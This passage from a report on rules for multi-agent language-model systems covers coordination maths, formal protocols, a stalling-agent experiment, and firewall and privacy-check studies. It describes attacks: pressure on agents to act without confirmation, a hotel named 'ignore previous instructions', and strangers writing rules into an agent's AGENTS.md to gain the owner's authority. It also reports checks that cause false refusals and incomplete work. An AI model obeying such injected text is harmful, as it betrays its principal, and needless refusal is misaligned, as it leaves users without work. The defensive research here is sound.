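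Anthropic deliberately relies on judgment, arguing that rules can't anticipate every situation. In a repair booking, for example, a strict rule against mentioning health could stop an agent from warning the engineer that Ines has a severe latex allergy. Anthropic also argues that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its character more broadly. A model that must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person.

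But Anthropic also accepts that clear rules make sense when errors are severe, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Conversations with strangers' agents often meet at least one of these conditions. A disclosure usually can't be reversed, and a hostile agent can keep rephrasing its request until one version works. By Anthropic's own criteria, then, there is a good case for firmer rules about what agents may disclose to strangers. The company expects to provide more detailed guidance on work involving several AI systems.

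### Ten agents with the same good rule

Even a sensible rule that every agent follows may not coordinate them. Suppose ten agents are in a group chat, someone asks an open question, and one answer would be enough. If each agent independently replies with probability $p$, the chance of exactly one reply is

$$P(\text{exactly one}) = 10\,p\,(1-p)^9.$$

A single agent that responded to 30% of messages might seem pleasantly restrained. With ten such agents, the results would be as follows:

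| Chance that each agent replies | No reply | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 39% | 26% |

The second row shows the best result agents can achieve when they choose independently. For $n$ agents, the chance of exactly one reply is highest when each replies with probability $p = 1/n$, and this maximum approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as the group grows. Making the agents less likely to reply reduces duplicates but leaves more questions unanswered.

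The replies can also set off further replies. Each reply reaches nine other agents, so at $p = 0.3$ it draws an average of 2.7 more, and the exchange tends to grow until something stops it. At $p = 0.1$ each reply draws an average of 0.9 more. The first round then averages one reply, and the whole exchange averages $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ replies.

This illustration doesn't model any real chatroom, because real agents don't choose at random. Agents that run on the same model with the same instruction file will often agree about which messages deserve an answer. That makes the problem worse, because if all ten always agree, either all of them reply or none do.

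The rule to stay silent once someone has answered helps only if the agents don't all start at once. Suppose all ten would answer and writing takes 20 seconds. Each waits for a random time of up to $T$ seconds, then checks the chat again before it starts to write. The chance that only one answers is $(1 - 20/T)^{10}$, which is about 35% if $T$ is 200 seconds and 71% if it is 600 seconds. With the longer limit, the first agent starts writing after 55 seconds on average, so the delay is tolerable. But a model can't wait between calls by itself, so the harness would have to add the delay. An agent that skips the wait could also still answer every question first.

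Another solution is to give the agents different roles. 0xranx's *Group Chat*, the documentation of a small bot project, describes a mode in which each bot decides whether to answer based on its own expertise and the other bots' roles. This suits a team whose owner has assigned the roles, but it wouldn't help ten heating companies' agents decide which of them should answer a question about boilers, because they would all be experts.

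A rule can also treat agents differently from people. In Synthetic Heart, another small project, *Peer SyntH Groups* lets an owner list the other bots in a group. By default, the owner's bot reads their messages but never answers them. In a less strict setting, it answers when another bot mentions it, unless that message is a reply to one of its own. This exception stops the kind of reply chain that OpenClaw's mention rule allows. However, the owner has to enter the other bots' identities in advance, which is difficult in a room that strangers can join.

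### What a written rule can be relied on to do

Plain language is still the obvious place to start. Ines doesn't need a programmer to write her rule about travel dates, and she can reread the file to see what she told the agent. A plain-language rule can also cover cases that nobody listed, particularly if it includes a reason. Such instructions can have large effects, as they did on leakage in AgentCIBench.

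If many owners keep OpenClaw's default template, their agents will share some manners without learning them from one another. This would be a common practice, though not yet an enforced norm.

How well an agent follows a written rule depends on its model and on whom it is interacting with. In the simulated Moltbook, an instruction to protect private information reduced GPT-5's leaks much more than GPT-5-mini's. The rule's wording also matters, because the abstraction paradox suggests that providing ready-made substitutes for private details can lead an agent to mention more.

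Social pressure can also change the file itself. OpenClaw's template encourages agents to record lessons in AGENTS.md and to add conventions as they learn what works. If a stranger persuades an agent to record a new custom there, the harness will insert it into the next session's system prompt, where Claude normally receives an operator's instructions. The stranger's request will then appear to have the owner's authority. An editable "constitution" linked from Ash's memory caused a similar problem.

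The SOUL.md template at least has the agent tell its user whenever it changes that file, but the AGENTS.md template has no such rule. Owners could add one, or better, make AGENTS.md read-only so that an agent can propose changes but not make them.

The remaining weakness is that other agents may follow different texts. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* shows that Hermes, another harness, loads its own selection of files, including SOUL.md and project files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. OpenAI has its own behaviour document, the Model Spec. Two OpenClaw owners may also have copied the template at different times, so one agent might always refuse to act as a proxy while the other does so on request. Neither agent can normally read the other's file, and reading it wouldn't prove that the other agent follows it.

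Some rules depend more than others on what the other agents' files contain. Ines's agent can keep her travel dates private, check a claim before acting on it, or stop sending thanks, whatever is in those files. But it can't take turns unless the other agents do too. A rule that open questions go to the agent whose name comes first alphabetically would produce exactly one reply to each question, but only if all ten agents had the same rule and the same list of names.

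## Norms written as formal protocols

Plain-language rules leave room for interpretation, so computer scientists have tried since the early 1990s to write unambiguous rules for software agents. Their agents were simple programs whose states and actions a designer could list, but proposals for agents built on language models have revived some of the methods.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered mobile robots that share a building but have different programmers. No single programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every step would get little else done. They proposed restricting the robots' actions in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they will avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

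In their formal model, a constraint is a pair $(a, \varphi)$, meaning that an agent may not take the action $a$ in any state where the condition $\varphi$ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer also picks a set $F$ of focal states, the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states $s_1$ and $s_2$, an agent in $s_1$ has a lawful plan that is certain to reach $s_2$, no matter which lawful actions the other agents take.

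A useful law can still be a bad one. One traffic law in the paper has all robots move constantly along the same winding loop through every square of a grid. They never collide and always reach their destinations, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot might need almost 10,000 steps to reach an adjacent square. A more permissive law, with one-way lanes and a right of way at junctions, allows much shorter routes if the robots can detect others nearby. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) later proposed choosing the useful law with the fewest constraints, which leaves agents the most freedom to change their plans.

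Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states. A computer can quickly check a proposed law, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. A law can be found quickly if few actions and laws matter in each state, the number of focal states is fixed, and agents can move between focal states using short plans with predictable steps. If a designer drops any of the conditions on focal states and plans without adding others, the problem is NP-complete again. This difficulty is less discouraging than it sounds because a designer has to find the law only once.

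The guarantee is a bigger difficulty for agents with different principals. Suppose the focal states are "no meeting" and "meeting booked". A useful law would have to ensure that an organiser can always get from one to the other, but if the others may lawfully reject every proposed time, no plan is certain to work. To guarantee a booking, the law would have to force people into meetings, which independent principals wouldn't accept. A realistic rule can guarantee only that the attempt to schedule a meeting ends.

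The theory also assumes that every agent obeys. A robot loses little by keeping to the right, but Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that following some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

### Labels that depend on beliefs

Two other projects of the 1990s focused on messages. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, had agents label each message with its purpose, such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, came from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. According to Sander and colleagues, it was the first organised effort to standardise how agents communicate. Both languages treat a message as a speech act, following the idea in philosophy that people use words to promise, order or warn, as well as to describe.

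In FIPA ACL, a teaching assistant's agent could send a message with the label "inform", the organiser's agent as the receiver and "free on Wednesday at ten" as the content. The standard defines the label by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Roughly, the sender must believe the content, intend the receiver to believe it too, and not think that the receiver already has a view on it.

In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can check whether an agent has followed this standard, because one company's agent can't look inside another's to see what it believes. Language models make the problem worse. Chugh and colleagues consider formally specified beliefs and intentions untenable for agents whose internals are opaque. For example, when Diego's agent passed on his false claim that a meeting was canceled, there was no agreed way to determine whether the agent believed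 it.

The labels could still help an agent tell a request from a statement of fact. They just can't show that the statement is sincere.

### One commitment from start to finish

Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. Researchers in this tradition write a commitment as

$$C(x, y, p, q),$$

which means that the debtor $x$ owes it to the creditor $y$ to bring about $q$ if $p$ becomes true. Suppose the heating company's agent writes to Ines's agent: "If you confirm by six on Wednesday, an engineer will come on Thursday between two and four." The commitment then develops as follows:

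1. The offer creates $C(\text{company}, \text{Ines}, \text{confirmation by Wednesday at 6}, \text{engineer on Thursday from 2 to 4})$. The company doesn't have to send anyone yet.
2. Ines's agent confirms on Wednesday at noon. The condition is now true, so the company owes her the visit unconditionally.
3. The engineer arrives on Thursday at 2:40. This discharges the commitment, and the company owes her nothing more under it.

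If Ines's agent hadn't confirmed in time, the commitment would have expired. If nobody had come by four, the company would have violated the commitment. Ines could also have released the company from it, for instance if the boiler had started working again.

Both sides can track the first two steps from the messages, without knowing what either agent believes. The third step is harder to track because an engineer's arrival isn't a message. Somebody has to report it, and the two sides could disagree about it. *Kiko* (2026), which describes a way to program agents that follow protocols, has the same problem with shipments, since a shipment may be a package in a truck.

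Commitments can also cover factual claims. If saying that the event is cancelled commits Diego to the truth of that claim, he is answerable to the organiser when the event turns out to be still on, whatever his agent believed.

But commitments leave the order of the conversation largely open. Ines's agent could ask for the engineer's name before or after it confirms, or not at all. That flexibility is useful for two agents, but commitments wouldn't stop eight agents from writing at once.

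### Session types

For high-value tasks, Chugh and colleagues propose that agents first agree on a contract that formally states who may send which message next. They cite commitments and multiparty session types as models. Kohei Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced multiparty session types in 2008 to describe a conversation among several programs and check that the programs' parts in it fit together.

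Li, Hou and Yoshida (2026), in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, give a compact notation. An exclamation mark stands for sending and a question mark for receiving, so $t!\mathrm{ask}$ means "send $t$ the message 'ask'". The symbol $\oplus$ marks a choice that the agent makes itself, and $\&$ marks a choice that another agent makes for it. If an organiser $o$ asks one teaching assistant $t$ about a single time, their parts are

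$$T_o = t!\mathrm{ask}.\;\&\{\,t?\mathrm{yes}.\mathrm{end},\;\; t?\mathrm{no}.\mathrm{end}\,\}$$

$$T_t = o?\mathrm{ask}.\;\oplus\{\,o!\mathrm{yes}.\mathrm{end},\;\; o!\mathrm{no}.\mathrm{end}\,\}$$

Each message one side may send matches a step where the other side can receive it. Neither side may send a thank-you after the answer, so an acknowledgment loop can't start.

Changing only one part can break the conversation. Suppose somebody edits $T_t$ so that the assistant's agent waits for a second question before it answers. The organiser's agent waits for the answer while the assistant's agent waits for the second question, so both wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock.

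Some changes are safe, however, and researchers call these refinements. An agent may accept more kinds of message than its part requires, use fewer of its sending options, or receive independent messages in a different order. Refinements suit agents with different principals, since each company could adapt its own part without asking the others to change theirs.

But an agent that always answers "no" is also a valid refinement of $T_t$, because "no" is one of its two options. The parts still fit together even though the meeting never takes place.

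With more participants, splitting a conversation into separate parts can require extra messages. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (2025) notes that the parts can't always reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) give a simple example in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. Agent A tosses a coin until it gets tails, and agent B has to take one step for each heads. B can't see the coin, so A must tell it each time whether to continue. Their software, ZipperGen, adds such control messages automatically when it turns a description of the whole conversation into a program for each agent.

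### Safety and liveness

People can analyse a contract for safety and liveness before any agent uses it. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, for instance that two assistants never end up with different times for the same meeting. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as the agents reaching a decision. A contract needs both properties, because agents that never send a message are safe but never reach a decision.

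A liveness rule requires that something eventually happen, such as agents reaching a decision. A log can't prove that the agents broke this rule, because the decision might still come. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline, such as 10:12, lets anyone check whether they met it. A safety rule forbids an event, so a log can prove that agents broke it by recording that event.

Some automatic checks cover less than liveness. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, defines a protocol as

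$$P = (S, A, s_0, F, \delta),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state and $F$ the set of final states. For each state and permitted action, $\delta$ gives the states that can follow. His software rejects a protocol if some state has no path to a final one. This rules out dead ends but not endless loops. A protocol under which two agents may either thank each other again or stop would pass, since they can always stop, but they might never do so. Sikaroudi adds a separate budget for tokens and tool calls, which would eventually cut them off.

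The proof that ZipperGen's programs never deadlock has a similar gap, because it assumes that every model call returns and every loop ends. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts for unresponsive models to future work. In their example, two models compare assessments of a medical diagnosis, and the designer has to limit the number of rounds. If the assessments still differ after the last round, the result is "unknown".

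### A contract for one staff meeting

Suppose a professor's agent wants to arrange a staff meeting with seven teaching assistants (TAs) this week. A contract could look like this:

| State | Who may send | Permitted message | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Organiser, to all | Request with up to five possible times | Collecting |
| Collecting | Each TA once, to the organiser | The times from the list that the TA can attend, or "none" | Deciding, after seven replies or ten minutes |
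| Deciding | Organiser, to all | One time that meets the quorum, or "no time" if none does | Booked or Not booked |
| Booked | Nobody | None | Final |
| Not booked | Nobody | None | Final |

Four clauses complete it:

- Quorum: the professor and at least six of the seven TAs must be able to attend. A TA whose agent doesn't reply counts as unavailable.
- Time limit: replies are due within ten minutes of the request and the decision within two minutes after that. If the organiser's agent sends no decision, the session ends as Not booked.
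- Stopping rule: once the session has reached a final state, the harnesses deliver no more messages in it and don't call the models again.
- Postponement: only the professor can cancel a booking or move the meeting to another week. The organiser's agent may start at most three sessions for the same meeting.

Let $R_i$ be the set of times that the $i$th TA accepts, which is empty if no reply comes. The organiser may book the time $s$ only if

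$$|\{\,i : s \in R_i\,\}| \ge 6.$$

If a message to the whole group counts as one, a session with a request, seven replies and a decision takes $1 + 7 + 1 = 9$ messages, and three sessions would take at most 27. On a service that carries messages only between pairs of agents, each session would take 21. These counts are calculated, because nobody has run agents under this contract. A model might also write several invalid drafts before its harness accepted one, which would use more computation without adding to the count.

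The contract satisfies liveness only in the sense that each session ends within twelve minutes, even if every other agent is silent. A session can end without a meeting if the TAs' only common free time isn't among the five offered, and the organiser then has to try again with other times. Asking each TA for all their free times would avoid this but reveal much more of their calendars.

The messaging service should announce when time has run out, and everyone should receive that announcement at the same point in the sequence of messages. If each harness used its own clock, one might mark the session as Not booked just before the decision arrived, while the others recorded a booking. The TAs' agents also can't check the quorum, because only the organiser's agent sees the replies. Sending the replies to the whole group would let them check it and would still take nine messages, but every TA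 would learn when the others are free.

### The agent that always had an excuse

In experiment E4, Chugh and colleagues tested what happens without such clauses. They repeated the staff-meeting scenario from their scheduling study but replaced one TA's honest agent with a faulty one that replied promptly but always with an excuse for why its principal couldn't meet. The table shows how often the agents succeeded when all were honest and when one was faulty.

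| Setting | TAs | All GPT-5.4 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages, shared session | 3 | 70% → 20% | 100% → 40% |
| Private messages, shared session | 5 | 50% → 50% | 80% → 40% |
| Group chat | 3 | 90% → 0% | 90% → 30% |
| Group chat | 5 | 60% → 10% | 80% → 50% |

With seven TAs and a staller, the GPT-5.4 agents succeeded in none of the private-message runs and 10% of the group-chat runs. The mixed configuration succeeded in 40% and 30%, respectively.

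The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the runs with a staller had to meet a stricter test. The honest agents had to propose the time themselves, without the faulty agent influencing it. If these figures also come from ten runs each, most of the individual differences are uncertain, and the GPT-5.4 agents with five TAs did no worse in private messages. But a fall from 90% to 0% is far too large to be chance, and seven of the eight comparisons differ in the same direction.

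The instructions didn't specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting, and the staller exploited this to delay it past the requested week. In one failed run, the professor's agent booked Wednesday at ten, then cancelled after Mara's agent asked to postpone. In a successful run, the professor's agent kept the booking and referred the request to the professor.

Different clauses would have helped at different points:

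| Problem | Clause that helps |
|---|---|
| A TA's agent never replies | Time limit |
| It replies promptly but rejects every time | Quorum that counts acceptances |
| It asks for a postponement after the booking | Only the professor may postpone |
| The agents keep thanking one another | Stopping rule |

A time limit alone would not have stopped the staller, because it replied promptly. The quorum has to count the people who accept a particular time, because if it counted replies, the staller's excuses would count too. Even this quorum wouldn't have been enough in Mara's case, because the professor's agent had already booked the meeting and then gave up the booking. The postponement clause would have kept the meeting in place.

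The quorum can exclude honest people. With a threshold of six, one staller can't block the meeting if the other six TAs share a free time on the list. But the agents will also go ahead without a TA who has a genuine conflict, because the contract doesn't distinguish conflicts from stalling. Lowering the threshold to five would protect against two stallers but could exclude two honest TAs. That may be acceptable for a staff meeting, but not for a thesis examination, which can't take place without the student.

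### The same rule in a prompt and in a protocol

Formal rules take more work to write than plain language, so they should achieve something that a good instruction doesn't. Sikaroudi tested whether they do, using an airline's customer-service agent that had to obtain an explicit "yes" before it changed a booking. In one version, the rule was only in the agent's prompt. In the other, the harness also enforced a protocol with two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and gave the model the tools for changing bookings only in the "confirmed" state. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to "confirmed", and any other message moved it back to "chatting".

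The customers were language models with instructions to resist the first request for confirmation, for instance by writing "just do it and stop asking". The results were as follows:

| Model | Rule | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Prompt only | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Protocol | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt only | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
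| GPT-4.1 | Protocol | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the same search for "yes" controls the tools and defines a violation. The agents with only a prompt broke the rule in about a quarter of runs under pressure, which is the more interesting result. The prompt alone was enough for Haiku with cooperative customers, who readily said yes, so a developer who tested it only on these customers would have concluded that it didn't need a protocol.

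The benchmark's own scoring missed many of the violations. In the first set of runs with Haiku, the agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks and still got full marks in 8 of them, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. In one GPT-4.1 run, though, the agent took "just do it" as permission and created a booking the customer had never asked for.

The protocol didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents passed. Haiku failed 13 task-runs under the protocol that it passed with the prompt alone. In 11 of these failures, it transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi then added an instruction to explain that a clear "yes" was necessary and to ask again. In the later runs, GPT-4.1 transferred fewer customers to a human under the protocol than without it. He hasn't tested the same model with and without the instruction, so it's unclear how much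 it helped. The study also covers only one kind of task.

### Who writes the contract

Chugh and colleagues leave open whether contracts should come from people, agents or software that starts with a description of the task. The organiser's agent is the most convenient author of a meeting's contract, but it could write terms that favour the organiser, such as setting the quorum at four of seven and offering only times that suit the professor. The other agents therefore need a chance to read the contract and decline before it binds them, and their principals may want a say in anything important.

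For common tasks, a neutral template would often be better. A university could publish one scheduling contract, as housing associations publish standard leases. The organiser's agent would fill in only the times, quorum and deadline, so people would have to examine the rules carefully only once.

Language models can already write unusual protocols, with mixed results. Bollig and colleagues asked six models to write a protocol that distributed an arithmetic problem among three agents. GPT-4.1 passed the automatic checks on the first attempt in all ten cases, but only six of its protocols gave the right answer. In the other four, it misapplied an instruction about division by zero and got −10 instead of 0. GPT-4o mini and two small open models didn't produce a single acceptable protocol, even with eight attempts per case. All of these models are old, and current ones would probably do better.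 But the automatic checks cover only whether the agents' parts fit together, so a protocol can pass them without doing what the person who requested it wanted.

Adapting an existing protocol seems to be easier for models. Li, Hou and Yoshida trained open models to propose refinements and had software reject the unsafe ones. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a change is safe, so the software relies on checks that work for many protocols. Between 95.6% and 99.5% of the results were valid, depending on the model. A heating company could use this approach to adjust its own part of a booking contract, but would still have to make sure the new version served its customers.

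### Cases the contract leaves out

Suppose one TA's agent knows that the meeting room is closed on Wednesday. Under the scheduling contract, it can send only a list of times. If it leaves out Wednesday, the other six TAs may still meet the quorum and turn up at a locked door.

The contract needs a default for cases like this. If agents may send only the messages it lists, as the scheduling contract requires, they can't exploit gaps in it, but they also can't pass on a useful warning. If they may send anything it doesn't forbid, the staller can again ask for a postponement.

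One compromise is an extra message called "problem", which each TA's agent may send to the professor once, with a short explanation. The booking would stand until the professor decided otherwise. A staller could misuse this to send the professor one pointless notice, but couldn't stop the meeting. A session could then take up to 16 messages instead of nine, though in most sessions nobody would use the extra message.

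Nobody can list every case in advance, so a complete contract is unrealistic for most tasks. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets whoever writes a procedure decide which parts of it to formalise. An expense claim, for example, can combine prose that tells a model how to read a receipt with exact rules about who may approve the payment. The model's output starts as a proposal, and the harness lets other agents rely on it only after it passes the checks that the procedure's author specified. This works well when one company runs the whole procedure. Agents with different principals would also have to agree on which parts to leave to judgment, and each side's model would then judge those parts.

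### What free text lets through

A formal protocol is least able to constrain the explanation in a "problem" message. A harness can easily check that the right agent sent the message at the right time, but the message would pass that check whether its text read "The dean has cancelled all meetings on Wednesday" or threatened the professor with a complaint. Chugh and colleagues expect scheduling norms to allow some free text about a meeting's purpose, and recognise that senders could use it to manipulate recipients.

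Even a very short text can be misread. Sikaroudi notes that his test, which searches for "yes", would accept "yes, but not that one" as consent. He recommends a button for real use, because a customer can't attach a condition to a click.

Contracts can follow the same principle by replacing sentences with fixed choices wherever possible. When a human reader or another agent needs more than a fixed choice, the sender can at least leave out whatever isn't meant for them. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) describes PACT, a protocol that lets an agent reason freely but controls which part of its output other agents receive. PACT wouldn't make that part true, but it would have helped in the scheduling study, where agents often sent each other their internal reasoning.

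Fixed choices don't remove every risk either. An organiser who kept starting new sessions with different times could reconstruct a TA's whole calendar from valid replies. The limit of three sessions per meeting helps, but the organiser's agent could get around it by inventing another meeting.

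## Checking messages and enforcing norms

A limit of three sessions per meeting, like any written norm, has no effect unless someone, or some software, checks whether agents follow it. An agent may misread the norm, and another principal's agent may ignore it because its principal gains from the breach. Each harness therefore needs a way to check incoming and outgoing messages, and a group of agents needs a way to deal with members that keep breaking the rules.

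### Five layers

Chugh and colleagues propose what they call a social harness. An agent's ordinary harness manages its dealings with its principal, and the social harness would manage its dealings with everyone else's agents. It has five layers:

| Layer | What enters | Check | What comes out | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | A signed message | Does the signature belong to the named agent, and whom does that agent represent? | A message with a known sender | Impersonation |
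| 2. Ordered delivery | Messages from several agents | Whose turn is it, and does everyone get the same text? | One shared sequence of messages | Replies that cross |
| 3. Personal firewall | One message | Are its format, its sender's authority and its content acceptable? | An accepted message, or a refusal or report | False claims and threats |
| 4. Shared norms | A task and its rules | Can the task finish safely under these rules? | Settings for the layers below | Stalling and endless thanks |
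| 5. Institutions | Signed records and complaints | Did an agent break a rule? | Consequences, such as loss of access | Deception and collusion |

The first two layers are meant to make some failures impossible. The firewall and the shared norms let an agent detect a bad message when it arrives, and institutions deal with whatever gets through.

A signature would have stopped the researcher who took control of Ash by changing his display name. But agents that have never met need someone to vouch for their signatures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the cryptographic standards exist, but no widely trusted public service issues and verifies agents' identities the way Let's Encrypt does for websites. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that a verified identity also doesn't prove a claimed ability. A heating company's agent can be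 authentic and still exaggerate what its engineers can repair.

The social harness is a proposal, and nobody has tested the full stack. Chugh and colleagues' experiments show how agents fail without it. The only part they tried was ordered group messaging, which didn't stop replies from crossing. They therefore propose that the second layer also grant each turn before a model writes. Most of the evidence for the other layers comes from separate tests of similar tools.

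### One message on its way in

Suppose Diego's agent proposes a meeting with the professor on Tuesday at two. In the field for the meeting's purpose it writes: "Your two o'clock is off, so this slot is open." The signature shows that the message really comes from Diego's agent. The professor's firewall could then check it in three steps:

1. Format: a program compares the message with the scheduling contract. Proposals are allowed, the time is valid, and the contract permits a short statement of purpose, so the message passes.
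2. Authority: the program looks up what Diego may do. A student may propose a meeting, so the message passes again. Only an event's organiser may cancel it, but the program doesn't notice the claimed cancellation because it is in the free text.
3. Content: a separate model reads the free text in an isolated context that contains the professor's policies. It reports that Diego claims a cancellation he has no authority to announce.

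The professor's agent then receives the proposal with the claim marked as unconfirmed, and the two o'clock slot stays taken until the organiser confirms. The isolation matters because hostile text can influence any model that reads it. If the checking model has no tools and no access to the calendar, the worst it can do is give a wrong verdict.

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter design in which the other side's free text never reaches the agent. A model converts each incoming message into fixed fields, such as room type or price per night. An ordinary program then deletes everything that isn't on the list for that task. Names become labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the agent as "hotel_3". Urgent sales talk is dropped because there is no field for it. A second firewall makes the user's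 own data less specific before the agent sees it, such as by replacing a home address with "the Paris area".

The test used 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. The other side's agent tried either to extract private information or to manipulate the user's agent. These are the results for travel planning, without and with both firewalls:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation that succeeded | Required parts of the task covered* |
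|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% → 7.8% | 55.3% → 3.3% | 96.6% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% → 9.2% | 32.6% → 2.3% | 90.5% → 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% → 7.3% | 4.4% → 1.1% | 95.2% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 1.2% | 83.1% → 96.2% |

*In the runs with privacy attacks.

Task success mostly held up, and it improved for two models. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the agents worked better with less irrelevant detail and no manipulation to distract them. The models are old, but newer ones might benefit too, because the firewalls brought all four to similar leakage rates from very different starting points.

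The second firewall relies on abstraction, which barely reduced leakage in AgentSocialBench. The results probably differ because Wang and Jiang's agents still had the private details and were instructed to use substitute phrases. With the firewall, the agent sees only the abstracted version, such as "the Paris area", so it can't reveal the street.

About three-quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded was upselling, mostly in insurance. An add-on the user doesn't need passes the firewall because it is still a valid product with a valid price. A made-up price also passes. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may also remove clues that would have made the agent suspicious. If the scheduling format had a field for cancellations, Diego's false claim would fit it, so the firewall would still have to check his authority.

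### One message on its way out

Now suppose Ines asks her agent to settle Friday's dinner with Marco's agent. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, describe a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent sends anything. Applied to the dinner, it would work roughly like this:

1. Triage: a model rates how sensitive each fact is. Ines's free evening is personal and her diagnosis is confidential. Her brother's diet falls into the most sensitive class because it concerns someone else.
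2. Planning: the system lists which facts would go to Marco, where each came from, why the agent has it, and what Marco already knows.
3. Inference: a model simulates what Marco could work out. He knows that Ines has given up grapefruit, so a request for low-salt food and an early finish might point to her medication.
4. Flow check: a model compares each planned use with the fact's original context. Ines's brother told her about his diet in confidence, so it shouldn't go to Marco.
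5. Verdict: the system approves the plan, blocks it, asks Ines, or sends the plan back for changes. It omits a fact altogether if a vaguer version would itself reveal something sensitive.

Her agent might then write: "Friday at eight suits Ines. Somewhere that cooks to order, please."

Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, in which an agent handled a user's email, calendar, notes and social media. For each sensitive fact, a hidden list specified who was allowed to know it. The recipients were invented people who never argued back, so the test doesn't show how the system copes with a persistent agent on the other side. The table compares agents without and with PrivacyFlow:

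| Model | Sequences without a leak | Average task success | Sequences with no leak and full task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 21.1% → 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 46.1% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 | 32.9% → 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 | 7.7% → 15.4% |
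| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 | 9.5% → 12.4% |

PrivacyFlow made leaks much rarer with every model, but it harmed task performance more with some models than with others. With GPT-5.4, it spoiled so many tasks that fewer sequences were both private and fully successful than without it.

Small leak rates add up over a sequence of tasks. If an agent avoids a leak in each task with probability $s$, independently of the others, it avoids leaks in all six tasks with probability $s^6$. Gemini 3.8 Flash with PrivacyFlow avoided leaks in 95% of tasks, and $0.95^6$ is about 74%, close to the 75.1% in the table. So even if only one task in twenty has a leak, about a quarter of these sequences will have at least one.

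A plain instruction to protect the user's privacy changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points in the three models tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got slightly worse. The instructions that worked well in AgentCIBench were more specific. One told the agent to first name the recipient and the relevant norms, which is closer to what PrivacyFlow does.

PrivacyFlow's approved plan is also only guidance, because the agent that carries it out can still see everything. Withholding details from the agent, as Abdelnabi and colleagues do, is safer but requires a set of rules for each kind of task. Their software learned those rules from example conversations, which show what assistants and users did, not necessarily what users would want on reflection.

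### Delay and false refusals

This checking takes time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow took about 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens. Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewalls add less overhead, since each adds one short model call per turn, and that call doesn't get longer as the conversation does.

Checks also stop things they should allow. On matched tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it introduced 240 task failures and fixed only 73. In 201 of the 240 failures, the agent hadn't leaked anything without PrivacyFlow either, so the failure brought no privacy benefit. The agent took no action in only 23 of these 201 cases, mostly because it refused. In the other 178 it did the job incompletely, for instance by leaving an important detail out of a message. That can be worse than a refusal because the user may not notice.

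An agent that is unsure can ask its user, but models differ widely in how often they do. With PrivacyFlow, GPT-5.4 asked in 89.4% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 3.1%. If an approved question counts as respecting privacy, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that leak nothing and achieve at least half of the task success rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. However, another model played the user, and it accepted most plans without objection.

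False refusals are a bigger problem in groups. The scheduling session described earlier involves 21 deliveries. If each recipient's firewall wrongly rejected 2% of proper messages, all 21 would get through in about 65% of sessions ($0.98^{21}$).

A strict format can also remove important information without anyone noticing. If the heating company's agent writes "Turn off the gas until the engineer arrives" and the booking format has no field for warnings, Ines's agent never receives the warning. An inbound firewall should at least notify the agent that it removed something, and keep the original where Ines can read it.

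### What only a third party can see

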